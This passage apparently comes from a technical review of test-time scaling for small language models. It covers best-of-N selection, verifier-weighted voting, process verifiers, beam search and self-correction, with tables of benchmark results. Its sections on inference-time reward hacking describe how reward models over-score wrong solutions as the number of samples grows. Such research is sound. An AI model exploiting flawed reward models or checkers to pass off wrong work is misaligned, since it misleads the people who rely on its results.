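For example, suppose scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.7 for right solutions, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for wrong ones. With 10 samples, the highest scores are about 2.5 for right solutions and 2.1 for wrong ones. With about 260 samples, both are 3.3. With 10,000, they are 4.0 and 4.3, so the top-scoring solution is usually wrong. If the standard deviations differed by 0.25 instead of 0.3, the crossover would come at nearly 3,000 samples instead of 260. The formula ignores how many solutions of each kind there are, so the crossover comes earlier on hard problems, where right solutions are scarce.

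Yano and colleagues tested the idea on the 10,000 samples per problem that Brown and colleagues had collected, scoring them with several reward models. Correct solutions had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong ones often varied more, and accuracy sometimes fell as N grew. Yano and colleagues also turned the formula into a stopping rule. After at least 32 samples, a program fits two bell curves to the scores without an answer key, and sampling stops once N passes the estimated N*. With the reward model that failed most often, the rule improved accuracy and used fewer samples on problems where best-of-N accuracy declines. It did not raise accuracy on the other problems.

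#### How common the decline is

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a rise followed by a fall as inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-N. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show that it depends on the top of the score ranking. Let Q(u) be the share of right solutions at score rank u, where u runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. The accuracy of best-of-N is then

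∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du

As N grows, the weight N u^(N−1) concentrates near u = 1. With 64 samples, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores about 47% of the time, since 1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.47. Accuracy can fall as N grows only if Q turns downward somewhere, meaning that a higher score goes with a lower chance of being right. A verifier can therefore do well on an ordinary test, which averages over all its scores, and still fail in best-of-N, which depends mostly on the highest ones.

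How accuracy changes with N depends on the distribution of the verifier's errors. If the errors follow the same bell curve for right and wrong solutions, accuracy keeps rising with N. If extreme errors are common, the highest scores eventually become unrelated to correctness, and accuracy falls back to that of a random sample. If wrong solutions have larger errors than right ones, accuracy can fall below that of a random sample even when the errors are bell-shaped, as in the example above.

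In practice, Gui and colleagues found few declines in accuracy. They drew 256 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K and MATH-500 and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, no decline was large enough to rule out chance. They also tested 13 reward models on five tasks with 32 responses per question. In 6 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, responses in the top eighth of the scores were right less often than the average response, and all six involved writing code. With one 7-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-32 was 17 points worse than picking a response at random.

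Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found a much larger decline on mathematics. With Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, best-of-N accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples, twice as many as Gui and colleagues drew. Accuracy also declined with reward models of 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, which were about the size of their main one. Gui and colleagues used reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters in their most detailed tests. Small verifiers, the kind that would fit on a phone, may therefore be more prone to this decline, although neither paper tested this directly.

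One example shows what fools a reward model, which ranked a wrong solution first among 1,000. In a problem about three people's laundry, Raymond does half as much as Sarah, but the solution took half of David's amount and answered 50 pounds instead of 100. The solution was long, set out in numbered steps and ignored the requested answer format.

Yu and colleagues reduce the score of unusual solutions like this one. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal state on the generator's typical solutions. Its prediction error is large on unusual text, so they subtract a multiple of the error from the score. On GSM8K this raised the peak to 82.6% and the accuracy at 512 samples to 81.1%. Choosing the most typical solution without using the reward score did nearly as well (81.3% and 80.3%), so the reward model added little. Some of the gain may also come from the answer format.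 Their best score on MATH-500 was 13.6%, far below what other researchers report for this model, which suggests that their program could not read many of the answers.

### Combining scores with votes

A verifier-weighted vote adds up the scores of all samples that reach the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total:

argmaxₐ Σᵢ sᵢ · 1(aᵢ = a)

where sᵢ is the verifier's score for sample i. Suppose seven samples reach the right answer with a score of 0.7 each, and one wrong sample scores 0.95. Best-of-N returns the wrong answer, but the weighted vote gives the right one 4.9 against 0.95.

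Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared the methods in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, using a generator with 32 billion parameters and a verifier with 1.5 billion. All methods except the one in the first row used the same 32 samples.

| Method | AIME24 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
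| Plain vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Best-of-N | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Weighted vote | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |

On all three mathematics tests, the weighted vote beat the plain vote, which beat best-of-N. The 1.5-billion-parameter verifier used only 2% as much computation as writing the samples, because it outputs a single number instead of written reasoning and reads only the final write-up, without the long reasoning before it. That percentage would be higher with a small generator. A 32-billion-parameter verifier that writes out its checks used about one and a half times as much computation as writing the samples.

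Weighted voting also works with small generators. Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, tested 1.5-billion-parameter models on AIME24, using each model as its own verifier. With 8 or more samples, the weighted vote beat both plain voting and best-of-N. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with 4-bit weights on MATH-500. With only two samples, the weighted vote scored 72.7%, compared with 70.0% for a plain vote and 71.0% for greedy decoding. The verifier's scores can break the tie when two samples disagree. The paper's lightweight verifier reuses results the generator computed while writing, so it does not have to process the solution again.

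#### When the right answer is in the minority

A weighted vote can pick the wrong answer even when the verifier judges the samples correctly. Suppose 5 of 100 samples reach the right answer and score 0.9 each, while 60 reach the same wrong answer and score 0.1 each. The totals are 4.5 and 6, so the wrong answer wins. With 1,000 samples in the same proportions, the totals are 45 and 60, and the wrong answer wins again. Best-of-N would have returned the right answer in both cases. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves more generally that, in the worst case, a weighted vote keeps failing as N grows, even if the scores are exact.

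Cases like this are also where a good verifier can improve most on a plain vote. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compared the two on problems where 32 samples included both right and wrong answers. When most of the samples were right, voting was nearly perfect and the verifier added nothing. Overall, on 472 such GSM8K problems, the verifier chose the right answer 76.5% of the time and voting 75.4%, a difference of about five problems. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, the verifier cut the share of wrong choices from 24.7% to 3.1%.

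Some methods combine the two ideas in other ways. The 2021 system did better when the highest-scored samples voted on the answer. The best number of voters was 3 to 5 with 100 samples and about 30 with 3,200. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that another set of samples could produce a different best-of-N winner. On one mathematics question, Qwen2.5-3B was right 30% of the time, and best-of-N stayed below 80% however many samples it used. On about 175 of 500 such questions, best-of-64 succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time.

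If the right answer is the most likely winner of best-of-N, repeating best-of-N many times and voting on the winners should find it. One method approximates this without extra model calls. It repeatedly draws small groups at random, with replacement, from the existing samples, takes the highest-scored solution in each group and returns the most common answer among these winners. The groups have to be small because, if each were as large as the whole set, the highest-scored sample would win at least 63% of them and the method would return the same answer as best-of-N. The method beat best-of-N in 25 of 30 combinations of generator, reward model and test.

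### Exact checkers

If a checker never passes a wrong solution, f is 0 in the formula and the base-rate problem disappears. Every accepted solution is right, even if the generator succeeds only 2% of the time. If the checker also passes every right solution, accuracy equals coverage, and more samples cannot lower it. According to Yano and colleagues, error then falls exponentially with N, whereas with an imperfect verifier in the bell-curve case it falls roughly as a power of N.

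Proof checkers such as Lean come closest to this. They test every step of a formal proof against fixed rules, but someone still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the original question. Running a program is a weaker check, because tests cover only some of the inputs. *KernelAudit* (2026) examined automatic validators for AI-written GPU programs. Depending on the validator, 51.7% to 66.9% of the accepted programs were wrong. These rates include test cases that the researchers constructed, so they do not show how often validators accept wrong programs in ordinary use.

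Even checking a final answer against a known correct one can produce errors. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) found that a simple text comparison rejected 35.1% of equivalent answers involving square roots and 25.4% of those involving fractions. Another checker allowed a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepted 10,001 when the right answer was 10,000. These checkers also need the correct answer in advance, so they can label a verifier's training data and grade tests but cannot check answers to new questions.

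Some problems have no known answer, but a program can check whether a candidate answer follows the rules. Voting works badly on these problems when many different answers satisfy the rules, because the correct samples split their votes. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) studies cause-and-effect questions of this kind. Its checker scores each candidate on six rule-based components, and the program returns the highest-scoring one.

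Word problems have no such rules. A calculator could not have corrected the kennel solution, because the mistake was in reading the question. Running a TinyGSM program has the same limit, since a program can run without errors and still compute the wrong quantity. A learned verifier has to judge whether the solution fits the question.

*T1* (2025) combines the two approaches by having small models write Python code to check a solution. This removed many wrong solutions that a verifier without code had accepted. Even a 1-billion-parameter model's code caught more than 85% of the wrong solutions that its larger teacher model had flagged. But the small models sometimes wrote faulty code that rejected correct solutions.

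## Verifiers that score each step and steer the writing

An outcome verifier scores only finished solutions, so when it rejects one, the generator has to start again from the question. The MATH solution on Vals AI's page, for example, was correct until an addition near the end. With a process verifier, which scores each step, a program can keep the earlier steps and have the generator redo the addition.

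Checking each step could greatly reduce how much the generator has to write. If a solution takes ten steps and the generator gets each one right with probability 0.8, a whole solution is right 10.7% of the time, so the generator writes 93 steps on average for each right solution. With a perfect step checker, it could rewrite each step until it was right and would need only 12.5. Real verifiers make mistakes, however, and one that steers the writing can push the generator off a path that would have led to the right answer.

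### Where step labels come from

A process verifier learns from labeled steps. In 2023, Lightman and other researchers at OpenAI built the training set PRM800K by having people judge the steps of solutions to MATH problems. Liu and colleagues note in their 2025 study of small and large generators that collecting labels this way is often expensive.

Math-Shepherd labels steps without human judges. A model continues the solution from a given step many times, and the step's label is the fraction of continuations that reach the known final answer. In the kennel problem, the answer is 147. If 8 of 10 continuations from the first step "The German Shepherds eat 3 × 5 = 15 kilograms a day" end in 147, that step's label is 0.8. The first step "The German Shepherds eat 5 × 7 = 35 kilograms a week", which is the mistake from the 2021 greedy solution, would get 0.1 instead of 0 if one of 10 continuations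 later multiplied the 35 by three dogs and reached 147.

The label therefore measures how likely the generator is to finish correctly from a step, which is related to whether the step is correct but not the same. Ten continuations also give a noisy estimate, with a standard error of about 0.13 for a label of 0.8. On hard problems the labels can be badly wrong. If the generator finishes correctly from a good first step only 1% of the time, all ten continuations fail about 90% of the time, and the step gets the same label as a wrong one. Another model might finish easily from the same step, so the labels partly depend on which model wrote the continuations.

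In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) trained separate verifiers for correctness and prospects. For each generator, they drew three solutions to each of 10,828 questions and continued every partial solution ten times, which makes roughly two and a half million continuations at around eight steps per solution. The prospects label for a partial solution was the share of its continuations that succeeded. For correctness, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marked the first wrong step in each solution. Steps before it got the label 1, the wrong step got 0, and later steps were left out of training. The correctness score therefore estimates the chance that a step is right if all the earlier ones are.

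### Turning step scores into one score

To rank whole solutions, a program has to combine the step scores. The usual choices are the lowest score, the last score, the average and the product. They can disagree, as in this made-up example with two solutions of four steps each:

| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Last | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98, 0.95, 0.30, 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
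| B | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.32 |

Solution A probably contains a mistake in its third step. The minimum and the product therefore rank it below B, while the last score and the average rank it above B. With the minimum, one wrongly low score can make a good solution rank poorly. The product penalizes longer solutions, so ten steps that each score 0.95 come out about level with five that each score 0.90.

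How much the choice of rule matters depends on the verifier. Liu and colleagues compared the rules on MATH-500 with two 7-billion-parameter verifiers. With one from the Skywork family, returning the single best solution scored 83.0% when solutions were ranked by their minimum step score, 84.4% by their last and 85.8% by their average, all below the 86.8% of a plain vote. With Qwen's verifier, every rule scored between 87.4% and 87.8%, a difference of two problems. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between the verifiers to their training labels. Qwen's developers had a language model check the automatic labels and remove wrong steps that had been marked as right, so a high score from their verifier is more trustworthy.

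Fadeeva and colleagues found larger differences when a verifier weighted the votes of 25 solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter generator. The average result over five tests was 61.1% using the minimum of the step scores, 59.4% using their product and 56.9% using their average. Most of the gap between the minimum and the product came from a logic test with only 100 questions.

### Beam search and separate subtrees

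Step scores are most useful while the generator is still writing. In verifier-guided beam search, the generator writes N candidates for the first step, and the program keeps the N/M with the highest scores. The generator then writes M continuations of each survivor, which makes N candidates again, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. (The beam search that did worse than voting in the 2022 self-consistency experiments ranked partial solutions by the model's own probabilities, with no verifier.)

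Here is one round on the kennel problem with N = 4 and M = 2. The scores are invented, and the verifier wrongly gives the highest score to a step in which the Bulldogs get as much food as the Shepherds.

| First step | Score | Beam search | Separate subtrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The five dogs eat 5 × 5 = 25 kilograms a day (wrong) | 0.95 | keeps | keeps |
| B. The Shepherds eat 3 × 5 = 15 kilograms a day | 0.90 | keeps | drops |
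| C. The Bulldogs eat 2 × 3 = 6 kilograms a day | 0.85 | drops | keeps |
| D. The Shepherds eat 5 × 7 = 35 kilograms a week (wrong) | 0.40 | drops | drops |

Beam search continues A and B twice each. The two continuations of A are "A week has 7 days" and "25 × 7 = 175". Both are correct taken alone, and they score 0.97 and 0.96. The continuations of B are also correct but score 0.94 and 0.93. The program keeps the two that started from A, so every remaining solution leads to 175.

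Diverse verifier tree search, the variant with separate subtrees, splits the candidates into N/M groups and runs a small beam search inside each. If A and B form one group and C and D the other, the search keeps the best of each group, here A and C. Later steps from A compete only with each other, as do those from C. The search ends with two solutions that give 175 and two that can still reach 147, and a vote or the verifier makes the final choice. When the scores are right, however, the program uses half its computation on a start that it should have dropped.

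### Which generators gain from step-by-step search

Liu and colleagues tested best-of-N and both kinds of search with the ten generators from their voting comparison (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) and seven process verifiers (1.5 to 72 billion parameters). Step-by-step search beat best-of-N for the small generators but lost to it for the large ones. They attribute this to large models seldom needing help with individual steps.

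The results by difficulty support this. Problems were classed as easy if the generator solved them in at least half of its attempts, and hard if it succeeded in fewer than a tenth. Below 7 billion parameters, best-of-N was better on easy problems and beam search was better on harder ones. From 7 to 32 billion, separate subtrees did well on easy and medium problems, and beam search did well on hard ones. At 72 billion, best-of-N was best at every level. Beam search's advantage on hard problems in the smaller models fits with what limits coverage, since the generator may not produce a right solution to a hard problem unless something steers it towards one.

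The next table gives MATH-500 scores for the Qwen2.5 generators, with the best verifier-guided method for each. The last column is the share of the vote's errors that the verifier-guided method removed.

| Generator | Plain vote | Best verifier-guided method | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 47.2% | 76.4% | 55% |
| 1.5 billion | 68.4% | 85.6% | 54% |
| 3 billion | 77.0% | 87.6% | 46% |
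| 7 billion | 83.6% | 91.0% | 45% |
| 14 billion | 85.6% | 91.0% | 38% |
| 32 billion | 87.0% | 90.6% | 28% |
| 72 billion | 87.2% | 91.8% | 36% |

After voting, a good verifier removes about half of the remaining errors for the smallest generators and about a third for the largest. These figures look better than a phone could achieve, for two reasons. Liu and colleagues seem to have picked the best method for each generator from results on the same 500 problems, which favors settings that did well by chance. The verifier can also be far larger than the generator. The 7-billion-parameter generator scored 91.0% with a 72-billion-parameter verifier and 88.0% with a 7-billion-parameter one.

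### Verifiers that do not transfer

Most people who use a process verifier use one trained on another model's solutions. Math-Shepherd's verifier was trained on solutions by a version of Mistral-7B, and the two RLHFlow verifiers on solutions by Mistral and DeepSeek models. When Liu and colleagues used these three to guide Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, the results were poor and sometimes worse than a plain vote. The Skywork and Qwen verifiers guided the same generator well, and its accuracy kept rising as the compute budget grew.

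With the three weaker verifiers, best-of-N usually beat search. Best-of-N uses the verifier's scores only to choose among finished answers, while search relies on them at every step. If the verifier has a 5% chance of dropping the only correct path at each step, that path has only about a 60% chance of surviving ten steps.

#### Solution length

A verifier's training data can affect how many tokens a search uses. The two RLHFlow verifiers started from the same Llama model, but one was trained on Mistral solutions that averaged 237 tokens and the other on DeepSeek solutions that averaged 333. With the same generator and budget, search guided by the DeepSeek version used nearly twice as many tokens.

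Liu and colleagues give an example in which the tendency toward short solutions led to a wrong answer. The problem asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The Mistral-trained verifier guided the generator to an 890-token solution that answers 660, which uses the digit 6. The verifier gave the step that introduced 660 a score of 0.87. With the DeepSeek-trained verifier, the generator tried 200, 220, 2200 and further numbers, and reached the right answer, 2220, after 2,419 tokens. This is a single hand-picked case, but the difference in token use was consistent.

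#### Mistakes with high scores

Other faults appear even on MATH, the dataset on which most of these verifiers were trained. One problem gives a right triangle DEF with its right angle at E, EF = 7 and sin D = 0.7, and asks for DE. The generator wrote that sin D is EF divided by DE, although the hypotenuse is DF. That step scored 0.90. The next two steps, which correctly solve the wrong equation and arrive at 10, scored 0.97 and 0.99. The correct answer is √51, about 7.1. Correct steps can also score low. In another solution, a correct simplification of √242 to 11√2 scored 0.53, and the correct final line scored 0.46.

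The triangle example has the same structure as the kennel example. After a wrong step, sound arithmetic built on it still scores highly. Scoring a solution by its last step therefore misses the error, and taking the lowest step score catches it only if the wrong step itself scored low.

### Why a wider search can do worse

Beam search has a further problem, which grows with the number of candidates. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, treat each score as a step's true quality plus random noise with standard deviation σ. One candidate among n is right, and its true quality exceeds that of the others by Δ. As in best-of-N, the best of the n − 1 wrong candidates gets a bonus for being the luckiest, of about

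σ√(2 ln(n − 1))

The right candidate is a single draw and gets no such bonus. The bonus overtakes its real advantage once n passes

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

The limit is about 8 candidates when Δ is twice σ and about 91 when Δ is three times σ, so a moderately better verifier supports a much wider search. Dalal and colleagues tested a version of beam search that generates k continuations for each of k partial solutions, so n = k² and the widest useful beam is √n̂, rounded down. When Δ equals σ, this width is 1, which means there is no search.

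The formula is pessimistic. With 15 wrong candidates, it gives a bonus of 2.33σ, while the true average is about 1.74σ. It also assumes only one right candidate however many the generator writes, but a wider pool usually contains more right steps as well as more wrong ones. Gui and colleagues showed for best-of-N that a larger pool does not lower accuracy when the share of right candidates is fixed and the noise is equally spread. So the limit marks where the best wrong step tends to outscore a lone right one, but search does not necessarily start to lower accuracy there.

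#### What the experiments found

Dalal and colleagues tested widths of 1 to 4 on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, from mathematics to medicine. They compared Math-Shepherd's trained step verifier with perplexity, a score that favors text the generator gave high probability and that needs no second model.

| Generator | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Step verifier, width 1 | Step verifier, width 4 |
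|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

Search guided by perplexity did not improve Qwen's accuracy and seems to have hurt the other two models, although the drops are only about one and a half standard errors or less. With the trained verifier, all three models were most accurate at width 4. The experiment therefore never reached a width at which a trained verifier fails, partly because running one subject at width 4 took about a week on a large graphics processor.

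Mistral gained the most, 8.9 points. Dalal and colleagues suggest that weaker generators benefit more from guidance. Another possible reason is that Math-Shepherd's verifier was built on Mistral-7B and trained on Mistral solutions, so it was the best match for this generator. That would also help explain why the same verifier did so badly with Llama in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

On one biology question, a search that used perplexity as the score kept a partial solution heading for a wrong option, which scored −3.0405, and dropped one heading for the right option, which scored −3.0496. Over 2,770 such choices in biology, the top two candidates' scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44% of cases. Dalal and colleagues recommend checking these gaps on a small trial run, which needs no answer key, and comparing a search width of 2 with a width of 1 where answers are available.

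Fadeeva and colleagues later found that widening beam search can lower accuracy with a trained verifier. They increased the beam width in steps from 1 to 8 on samples of 100 problems, using a 7-billion-parameter verifier trained on MATH. Beam search stayed competitive on MATH itself, but accuracy with correctness scores began to fall at a width of about 5 on olympiad problems and about 3 on school science questions.

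### Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency

Fadeeva and colleagues drew the conclusion that a program should let the verifier influence the writing without always obeying its top score. Their method writes one solution at a time:

1. The generator proposes a next step.
2. One verifier estimates V, the chance that the step is correct, and another estimates Q, the chance that a solution continued from here reaches the right answer.
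3. The program accepts the step with probability w = (V × Q)^α, where α sets how much weight the verifiers get.
4. If the program rejects the step, the generator proposes another, up to five in all. If all five fail, the program picks one of them at random, with weights of w / (1 − w).
5. The accepted step joins the solution, and the cycle repeats until the solution is complete.
6. The program writes five solutions independently in this way and returns the most common answer.

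Suppose two proposed steps both have V = 0.95, but one has Q = 0.80 and the other Q = 0.40. At α = 1 the program accepts them with probabilities 0.76 and 0.38, so the better step is twice as likely to pass. At α = 5 the probabilities are 0.25 and 0.008, so it is 32 times as likely. A high α therefore makes the program behave more like beam search. At α = 0 it accepts every step, and the method becomes a plain vote.

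The Q score is included because a correct step can be useless. One olympiad problem defines a sequence by doubling a number and adding 1, and asks how long a related sequence can consist of prime numbers. Guided by correctness scores alone, beam search wrote out the terms up to the 21st. Nearly every step scored 1.000, but none came closer to the divisibility argument that solves the problem.

Random acceptance also keeps the solutions more varied. On 100 MATH problems, this method at α = 5 produced at least one correct finished solution for 85, compared with 80 for ordinary sampling and 78 for beam search, which picks the top correctness scores.

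Fadeeva and colleagues proved that accepted steps follow exactly the target distribution, in which the generator's probability is multiplied by w. The random pick after five rejections only approximates it. They call that case relatively infrequent, but in their measurements it occurred in 46% of steps at α = 1 and 67% at α = 10, averaged over the five tests. In the example, even the better step has an acceptance probability of only 0.06 at α = 10, so five proposals as good as that one would all be rejected 72% of the time. At the settings that score best, the method mostly draws five candidates and makes a weighted random choice.

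#### Results with three small generators

The generators were Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5 billion parameters, Llama-3.2 with 3 billion and Gemma 3 with 4 billion. The table gives average accuracy over five tests: MATH-500, olympiad problems, science questions, commonsense questions and logic puzzles. Beam search and the new method both used five solutions and five candidates per step.

| Method | Qwen, 1.5 billion | Llama, 3 billion | Gemma, 4 billion |
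|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 47.9% | 34.1% | 58.8% |
| Plain vote, 25 samples | 56.2% | 54.2% | 67.0% |
| Verifier-weighted vote, 25 samples | 59.4% | 55.3% | 70.2% |
| Beam search by correctness | 46.0% | 35.9% | 65.7% |
| Beam search by prospects, then a vote | 60.7% | 61.1% | 66.8% |
| Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency, best α | 63.1% | 63.3% | 70.4% |

On average, the new method leads its best rival by 2.4 points with Qwen, 2.2 with Llama and 0.2 with Gemma. These leads use the best of four values of α for each generator, picked using the test results. With α fixed at 10, the method leads by 2.4 points with Qwen and 1.4 with Llama, but with Gemma it falls 0.5 points behind the verifier-weighted vote, a much simpler method in which the verifier runs only on finished solutions. The average also gives the 100 logic puzzles as much weight as the 675 olympiad problems.

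Beam search by correctness did worse than a single sample for the 1.5-billion-parameter generator, and the losses came from the tests outside mathematics. On the logic puzzles, where each question has two possible answers, Llama scored 14% with this method. Guessing would score 50%, so most of its solutions must have ended without a readable answer. The method used about 42,600 tokens per problem, which suggests that many solutions kept adding correct but pointless steps until they reached the length limit.

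All of this depends on verifiers much larger than the generators. The correctness verifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, has 7 billion parameters, and the prospects verifier is a copy with further training in the last 4 of its 28 layers. The published compute estimate is about 290 trillion operations per problem for the 1.5-billion-parameter generator at α = 10, but it assumes that the two verifiers share their first 24 layers, which Fadeeva and colleagues did not implement. Counting both verifiers in full raises the estimate to about 470 trillion, compared with 45 trillion for a plain vote among 25 samples. Even by the shared-layer estimate, the best setting for Llama used 2.4 times as much computation as the nearest rival.

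A phone would need a lighter verifier. Fadeeva and colleagues also tried two verifiers of about 19 million parameters each, which read the internal state that the 1.5-billion-parameter generator already computes. With these verifiers, the method averaged 56.2% at its best α, against 55.5% for a plain vote among 25 samples, and generated about a quarter fewer tokens. The gain is small, but the verifiers add negligible memory.

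The verifiers can also steer a generator away from a right answer. One science question was whether the word "pink" belongs on a dictionary page with the guide words "parrot" and "property". It does, because it falls between them alphabetically. Plain voting gave the right answer, but the verifier, trained on mathematics, gave high scores to solutions based on whether the words were related in meaning, and the guided solutions answered no.

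### Spending more on difficult steps

When a program accepts or rejects one step at a time, the generator automatically makes more attempts at harder steps. If the program accepts a quarter of the proposals for a step, that step takes four attempts on average, while an easy step may take one. *LATTS* (Uscidda, Trager and colleagues, 2025) used this idea a year earlier with a single 7-billion-parameter verifier, accepting a step either with a probability equal to its score or whenever the score passes a fixed threshold.

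The program allows up to 32 attempts per step. If all fail, it can stop, accept the best rejected step, start over, or delete the previous step and rewrite that one first. Deleting the previous step worked better than starting over and used less computation. This makes sense when the attempts fail because of an earlier mistake that the verifier missed.

The best threshold depended on how many solutions the program wrote. For a single solution by Llama-3.2-1B on MATH-500, accuracy rose steadily as the threshold increased to 0.99. For a vote among many solutions, lower thresholds did better, because strict ones make the solutions too alike. On harder AIME problems, with a 3-billion-parameter generator, the strictest threshold was best at every budget.

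With about 100,000 tokens per problem, the 1-billion-parameter generator scored about 15 points higher with this method than with beam search, and it matched beam search's best result with about a fiftieth of the tokens. Uscidda and colleagues did not count the verifier's computation, but including it would probably not reverse the result. In one comparison at a similar number of tokens, their method called the verifier about 20 times per problem, while beam search called it about 80 times.

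#### Dividing samples among lines of reasoning

Other adaptive methods keep many partial solutions going and decide how many continuations each one gets. In *Every Rollout Counts*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) worked out the ideal division, assuming that partial solutions succeed or fail independently. It depends on how reliable the scores are. If the scores are certain to be accurate, the program should put every continuation on the top partial solution, as a very narrow beam search does. If the scores are almost entirely uncertain, it should give one continuation to each of as many partial solutions as possible. In between, the number of continuations each one gets should rise roughly in line with its score.

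The independence assumption usually fails, because several candidates often follow the same line of reasoning. Suppose four partial solutions to the kennel problem have equal scores, but three work out the daily total first and the fourth works out each breed's weekly total. Dividing continuations by score gives the daily approach three quarters of them only because the generator wrote it three times. DORA, the paper's method, uses a small extra model to measure how similar the candidates are and lowers the share of those that resemble others, so each approach here would get about half.

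The table shows results for Llama-3.2-1B on MATH-500, with a 7-billion-parameter verifier. "Shares by score" is the division without the correction for similarity.

| Method | Solutions in parallel | Accuracy | Operations per problem | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 256 | 63.6% | 2.9 quadrillion | 345 seconds |
| Separate subtrees | 256 | 62.0% | 3.0 quadrillion | 253 seconds |
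| Shares by score | 256 | 67.4% | 3.1 quadrillion | 490 seconds |
| DORA | 64 | 68.7% | 0.9 quadrillion | 124 seconds |

Avoiding repeated lines of reasoning helped more than quadrupling the number of solutions. In the paper's breakdown of the beam search figure, the verifier accounted for seven eighths of the computation, because it has about seven times as many parameters as the generator and processes nearly everything the generator writes. Counting only the generator's tokens would therefore miss most of the computation.

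## Small models checking and correcting their own work

Most of the verifiers described so far were separate models, often larger than the generator. Having the generator check its own answers would save memory on a phone. In self-correction, a model writes an answer, criticises it and then writes a revised one. The revision is new text, so it can be correct even when every earlier sample was wrong.

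The argument for self-correction is that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Solving (3x − 9)/2 = x + 37 takes several steps of algebra, but checking x = 83 takes one substitution, which gives 120 on both sides. A model that checks better than it solves should detect some of its own mistakes and then be able to repair them.

The argument is weaker for word problems. Checking the kennel answer of 147 means redoing the food calculation, which is about as hard as solving the problem.

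### What feedback can contain

The greedy solution to the kennel problem gave 49. The least informative feedback is the word "wrong", which rules out only 49. More informative feedback identifies the multiplication of 5 by 7 as the error, so the model can rewrite the solution from that step. A full critique also explains that this step leaves out the number of Shepherds.

A model's critique of its own work comes from the same parameters that produced the mistake, while outside feedback can add information the model lacks. That feedback can be just a right-or-wrong verdict from an answer key, a value computed by a program, or a full critique from a stronger model.

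### Detecting errors and repairing them

Revision can also damage answers that were right. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, write the resulting change in accuracy as

(1 − p)r − pd

where p is the accuracy of the first answers, r is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and d is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Revision raises accuracy only if p is below r / (r + d).

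Suppose a model flags 60% of its wrong answers and repairs a quarter of those, so it fixes 15% of its wrong answers. It also flags 10% of its right answers and spoils half of those, so it loses 5% of its right answers. Self-correction then raises accuracy only if the model starts below 75%. A model that starts at 40% gains 7 percentage points, and one that starts at 80% loses 1. Small models often start low, which leaves them more to gain, but only if they can detect and repair errors.

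Models that detect more of their own errors do not always correct more of them. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested three commercial models, none of them a small open one, on their own wrong answers to harder GSM8K problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% of its wrong answers as wrong, while Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10.1%. When asked to check and correct their solutions, they corrected similar shares, 26.8% and 29.1% respectively. A model can correct an error without detecting it by solving the problem again. The detection figures are hard to interpret because the test included only wrong answers, so a model that called every answer wrong would score 100%.

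Li then had each model name the faulty step and gave it that location as a hint. The repair rate fell to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and 12.8% for Claude. DeepSeek repaired 8 of 30 errors, up from 5, but these numbers are too small to mean much. Li suggests that the models may have named the wrong step or become stuck on their original reasoning.

### Self-correction without outside feedback

Several papers in 2023 reported large gains from self-correction. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of these gains depended on an answer key. In those experiments, the program compared each answer with the key and stopped revising once it was right, so revision could never change a right answer to a wrong one.

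When GPT-3.5 was told which of its answers were wrong, based on an answer key, its accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options. Much of the CommonSenseQA gain needs no reasoning, because guessing a new option at random after each "wrong", for up to two rounds, would fix half of the errors on average and raise accuracy to 87.9%.

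Huang and colleagues then removed the key. The model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, for one or two rounds.

| Model | GSM8K, first answer | GSM8K, after two rounds | CommonSenseQA, first answer | CommonSenseQA, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
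| Llama-2-70B | 62.0% | 36.5% | 64.0% | 36.5% |

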